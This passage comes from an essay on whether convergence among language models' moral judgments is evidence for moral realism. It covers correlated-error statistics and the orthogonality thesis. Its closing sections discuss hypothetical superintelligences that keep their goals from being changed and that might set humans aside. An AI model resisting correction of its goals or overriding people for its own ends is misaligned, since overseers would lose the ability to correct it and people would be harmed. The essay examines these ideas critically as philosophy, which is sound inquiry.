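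This study compares languages, so it doesn't show how much the 13 models agree with one another. Poor Hindi could also explain some of the low score in Hindi. The finding about reasons comes from a single model, and another model classified its explanations.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a comparison of models with people. Three people judged each of 500 short cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of the human judges in 88% to 89% of cases. The models agreed with one another in 91% of cases, slightly more often than the people agreed with one another (88%). Corrected for chance, agreement among the three models was 0.82, close to Madur's 0.78.

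For some of the cases, people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. In one, a driver says he needn't pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. Everyone rejected this excuse, but two of the three people chose the reason that the theft was irrelevant to the toll, while every model chose "morally wrong". Similarly, in the other cases about excuses, people most often chose the reason that the excuse was irrelevant (38%), while the leading models most often chose the reason that something was morally wrong (57%). In everyday cases of wrongdoing, the moral principles chosen by the leading models overlapped much more (0.69 out of 1) than those chosen by people (0.42).

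The two studies probably reach different conclusions about reasons because they categorize reasons differently. Farid and colleagues used broad categories such as utilitarianism, which make a lot of reasoning look alike. Machidon and colleagues used narrower ones that distinguish, for example, breaking a promise from showing disrespect. Their result makes it harder to extend Wiggins's explanation to machines, since he thought that people agree about slavery because the same considerations leave them nothing else to think. But the reasons a model or a person gives may not be what produced the verdict.

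Recent models seem to agree on clear cases and on which acts are worse than others, and to agree with one another more than with people. They agree much less on where to draw the line in disputed cases. Madur tested GPT-5.5 and the others in spring 2026, and companies have released stronger models since, so this may have changed.

### Shared texts and deliberate training

Even complete agreement among these models would be weak evidence of moral truth, because they learned from much the same writing. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data explains why the models' preferences are becoming more alike.

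Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They examined seven models, each in a version trained only to predict text and a version trained further to follow instructions. The text-prediction versions already distinguished between kinds of moral concern, such as care, loyalty and authority, in a way that resembled human judgments. The further training changed some of this structure.

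Developers use that further training to influence what models say about right and wrong. They reward answers that human raters prefer, and some also write principles for the model to follow. This training can change a model's values considerably. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell, even in situations not covered in the training. If several companies train their models to be kind, honest and wary of violence, we should expect those models to agree that poisoning dogs is wrong.

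We can see the problem by applying the test we used for atoms. If most of the training texts had defended slavery, and developers had rewarded models for defending it, the models would presumably defend it too. If the moral truth had been different but the texts and training had stayed the same, the models' answers would be the same as they are now.

A realist could reply that people wrote those texts after discovering some moral truths, so those truths help explain the models' answers. If so, the evidence for moral truth is the human agreement, which the models only repeat. Counting the models' agreement as further evidence would be like the example Ludwig Wittgenstein gave of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

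Models also converge where there is probably no truth to find. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares the sentences models pick out as worth highlighting in 120 web documents with those readers had highlighted for their own purposes. On a scale of agreement where two readers typically score 0.04, two models from 2024 scored 0.06 and two from 2026 scored 0.18. Hardly anyone thinks there are objective facts about which sentences deserve highlighting. So we should expect newer models to agree more about ethics too, whether or not there are moral facts.

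### Ten witnesses who make the same mistakes

Statisticians can calculate how much evidence is left when sources share their mistakes. If ten witnesses estimate a burglar's height and their errors are unrelated, some will guess too high and others too low, so the average will be better than a typical single guess. Averaging will help much less if the witnesses discussed the burglar first, because they will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

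Let σ² be the variance of each witness's error, which measures how large the errors typically are, and let r be the correlation between any two witnesses' errors. The variance of the average of n estimates is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

With m fully independent witnesses, it would be σ²/m. If we set the two equal, we find how many independent witnesses the n witnesses are worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

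For ten witnesses whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, this gives

m = 10/(1 + 9 × 0.9) = 10/9.1 ≈ 1.1

The other nine witnesses together add about as much evidence as a tenth of an independent witness. Finding more people from the same pub hardly helps, because m never exceeds 1/r, however large n gets.

| Correlation between errors | What ten witnesses are worth | What any number of witnesses can be worth |
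|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer among 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, while the expected number with independent errors was less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

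*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models that judged which of two answers was better. The correlation was lower, at 0.21, and the ten models were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Choosing models from different families did not get rid of the shared errors.

Zhang's figure of 0.94 is the correlation between the models' judgments, but the formula uses the correlation between their errors, so we can't put 0.94 into the formula and conclude that ten models are worth about one moral witness. Ten accurate thermometers in the same garden will also agree almost perfectly over a year, because they all measure the same changes in temperature. To find out how often models make the same moral errors, we would need to know the right answers to moral questions. Kohli could use the majority of 100 people as a standard because what a sentence implies depends largely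 on how people understand it, but a moral realist can't accept a majority as the standard for ethics. We have good reasons to think that the models' moral errors are correlated, but we can't say how strongly.

### Why disagreement proves little either

Training can make models disagree about morality even if there are moral truths, just as it can make them agree if there are none. If a developer trained one model to insist that 7 + 5 is 13, its disagreement with other models would be no reason to doubt arithmetic. Kirgis found that models from the same company give similar moral ratings, as we would expect if each company's training influenced those ratings in its own way, although Kirgis couldn't show that this was the cause. The models in Farid's study gave different verdicts when the language changed, and a model's disagreement with itself is a poor reason to deny that there are moral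 facts.

A more informative experiment would be to train models to hold opposed moral views, let them think at length without rewarding any particular verdict, and see whether they come to agree. This would be closer to Williams's question about agreement under the most favourable conditions.

Madur's study includes a very small version of this experiment. Madur asked each model for three immediate answers to each scenario and three more with "thinking mode" on, which lets the model reason before answering, and then compared the majority verdicts. The five models form ten pairs, and on the 21 disputed scenarios the average number of pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7. But thinking also produced a dissenter in four scenarios where the models had been unanimous. The improvement could easily be due to chance, given how many comparisons Madur made. Some of the thinking was also very brief,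 with Claude using an average of 33 tokens, or about a sentence or two.

Even a clear result from longer reasoning would be hard to interpret, because models learn which moral arguments count as good from human texts. Networks can learn about orbits from the positions of planets alone, but nobody knows what the equivalent raw data for ethics would be.

### The orthogonality thesis

Many AI researchers doubt that machines will converge on human values because of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended this thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a machine far more intelligent than any human could want only to make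 as many paperclips as possible, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for minor exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals.

The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs never move us to act without some desire, but doesn't depend on that view. Even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, the machine's desire for paperclips might be stronger. The machine might also never form those beliefs, because understanding moral truth may take an ability that being good at planning doesn't provide. Bostrom borrows an example from Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. We may call this man irrational, but he could still be very good at planning how to move all his pain to Tuesdays.

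The usual reply is that a good enough reasoner would discover the moral truth and follow it. *What might superintelligences value?* traces this idea to Immanuel Kant. His followers think some things are worth wanting and others are not, so rational beings will come to want the same things as they learn more. For instance, superintelligent machines might try to understand why the universe exists, discover that it has a purpose, and adopt that purpose as their own. *Against Coercion* argues that if moral realism is true, an AI system that is a genuine moral agent will follow objective values even if its designers don't want it to.

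This reply depends on three views that philosophers dispute. The first is moral realism. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) points out that the reply also depends on cognitivism, roughly the view that moral judgments are beliefs that can count as knowledge, and internalism, the view that making a moral judgment involves being motivated to act on it.

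Defenders of the reply can fairly point out that Bostrom's thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which are likely. We can imagine a superintelligence that rejects the theory of evolution, but we don't expect to meet one, because anything that reasons well about biology will find the evidence. Perhaps a superintelligence would find out in the same way that paperclips aren't worth much. But the comparison works better for beliefs than for goals, because evidence can correct a machine's mistake about evolution, while a machine that wants paperclips need not be mistaken about anything. Bostrom adds that such a machine would have a reason to protect its goal from change, since a future version that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips.

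The orthogonality thesis is about goals, so it is compatible with complete convergence in moral belief. A superintelligence could study ethics and conclude, as we do, that it is wrong to melt down a hospital's beds for paperclips. It might defend this conclusion better than any human philosopher and still melt down the beds. Like Clarke-Doane's alien, it would know what it ought to do and still have to decide whether to do it.

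Internalists would object that a machine that felt no reluctance to melt the beds wouldn't believe that melting them was wrong. It would only know that humans call it wrong. If internalists are right, convergence in moral belief would bring some convergence in motivation. But most internalists require only a slight reluctance, which a strong desire for paperclips could easily outweigh.

Even if the Kantian reply is correct, it does not guarantee that machines and humans would agree. The Oxford University Press essay warns that superintelligences built to be friendly might one day conclude that humans don't matter, and set us aside in pursuit of some higher purpose. Most people would reject that conclusion and would have to work out whether the machines had discovered something about ethics or made a terrible mistake.
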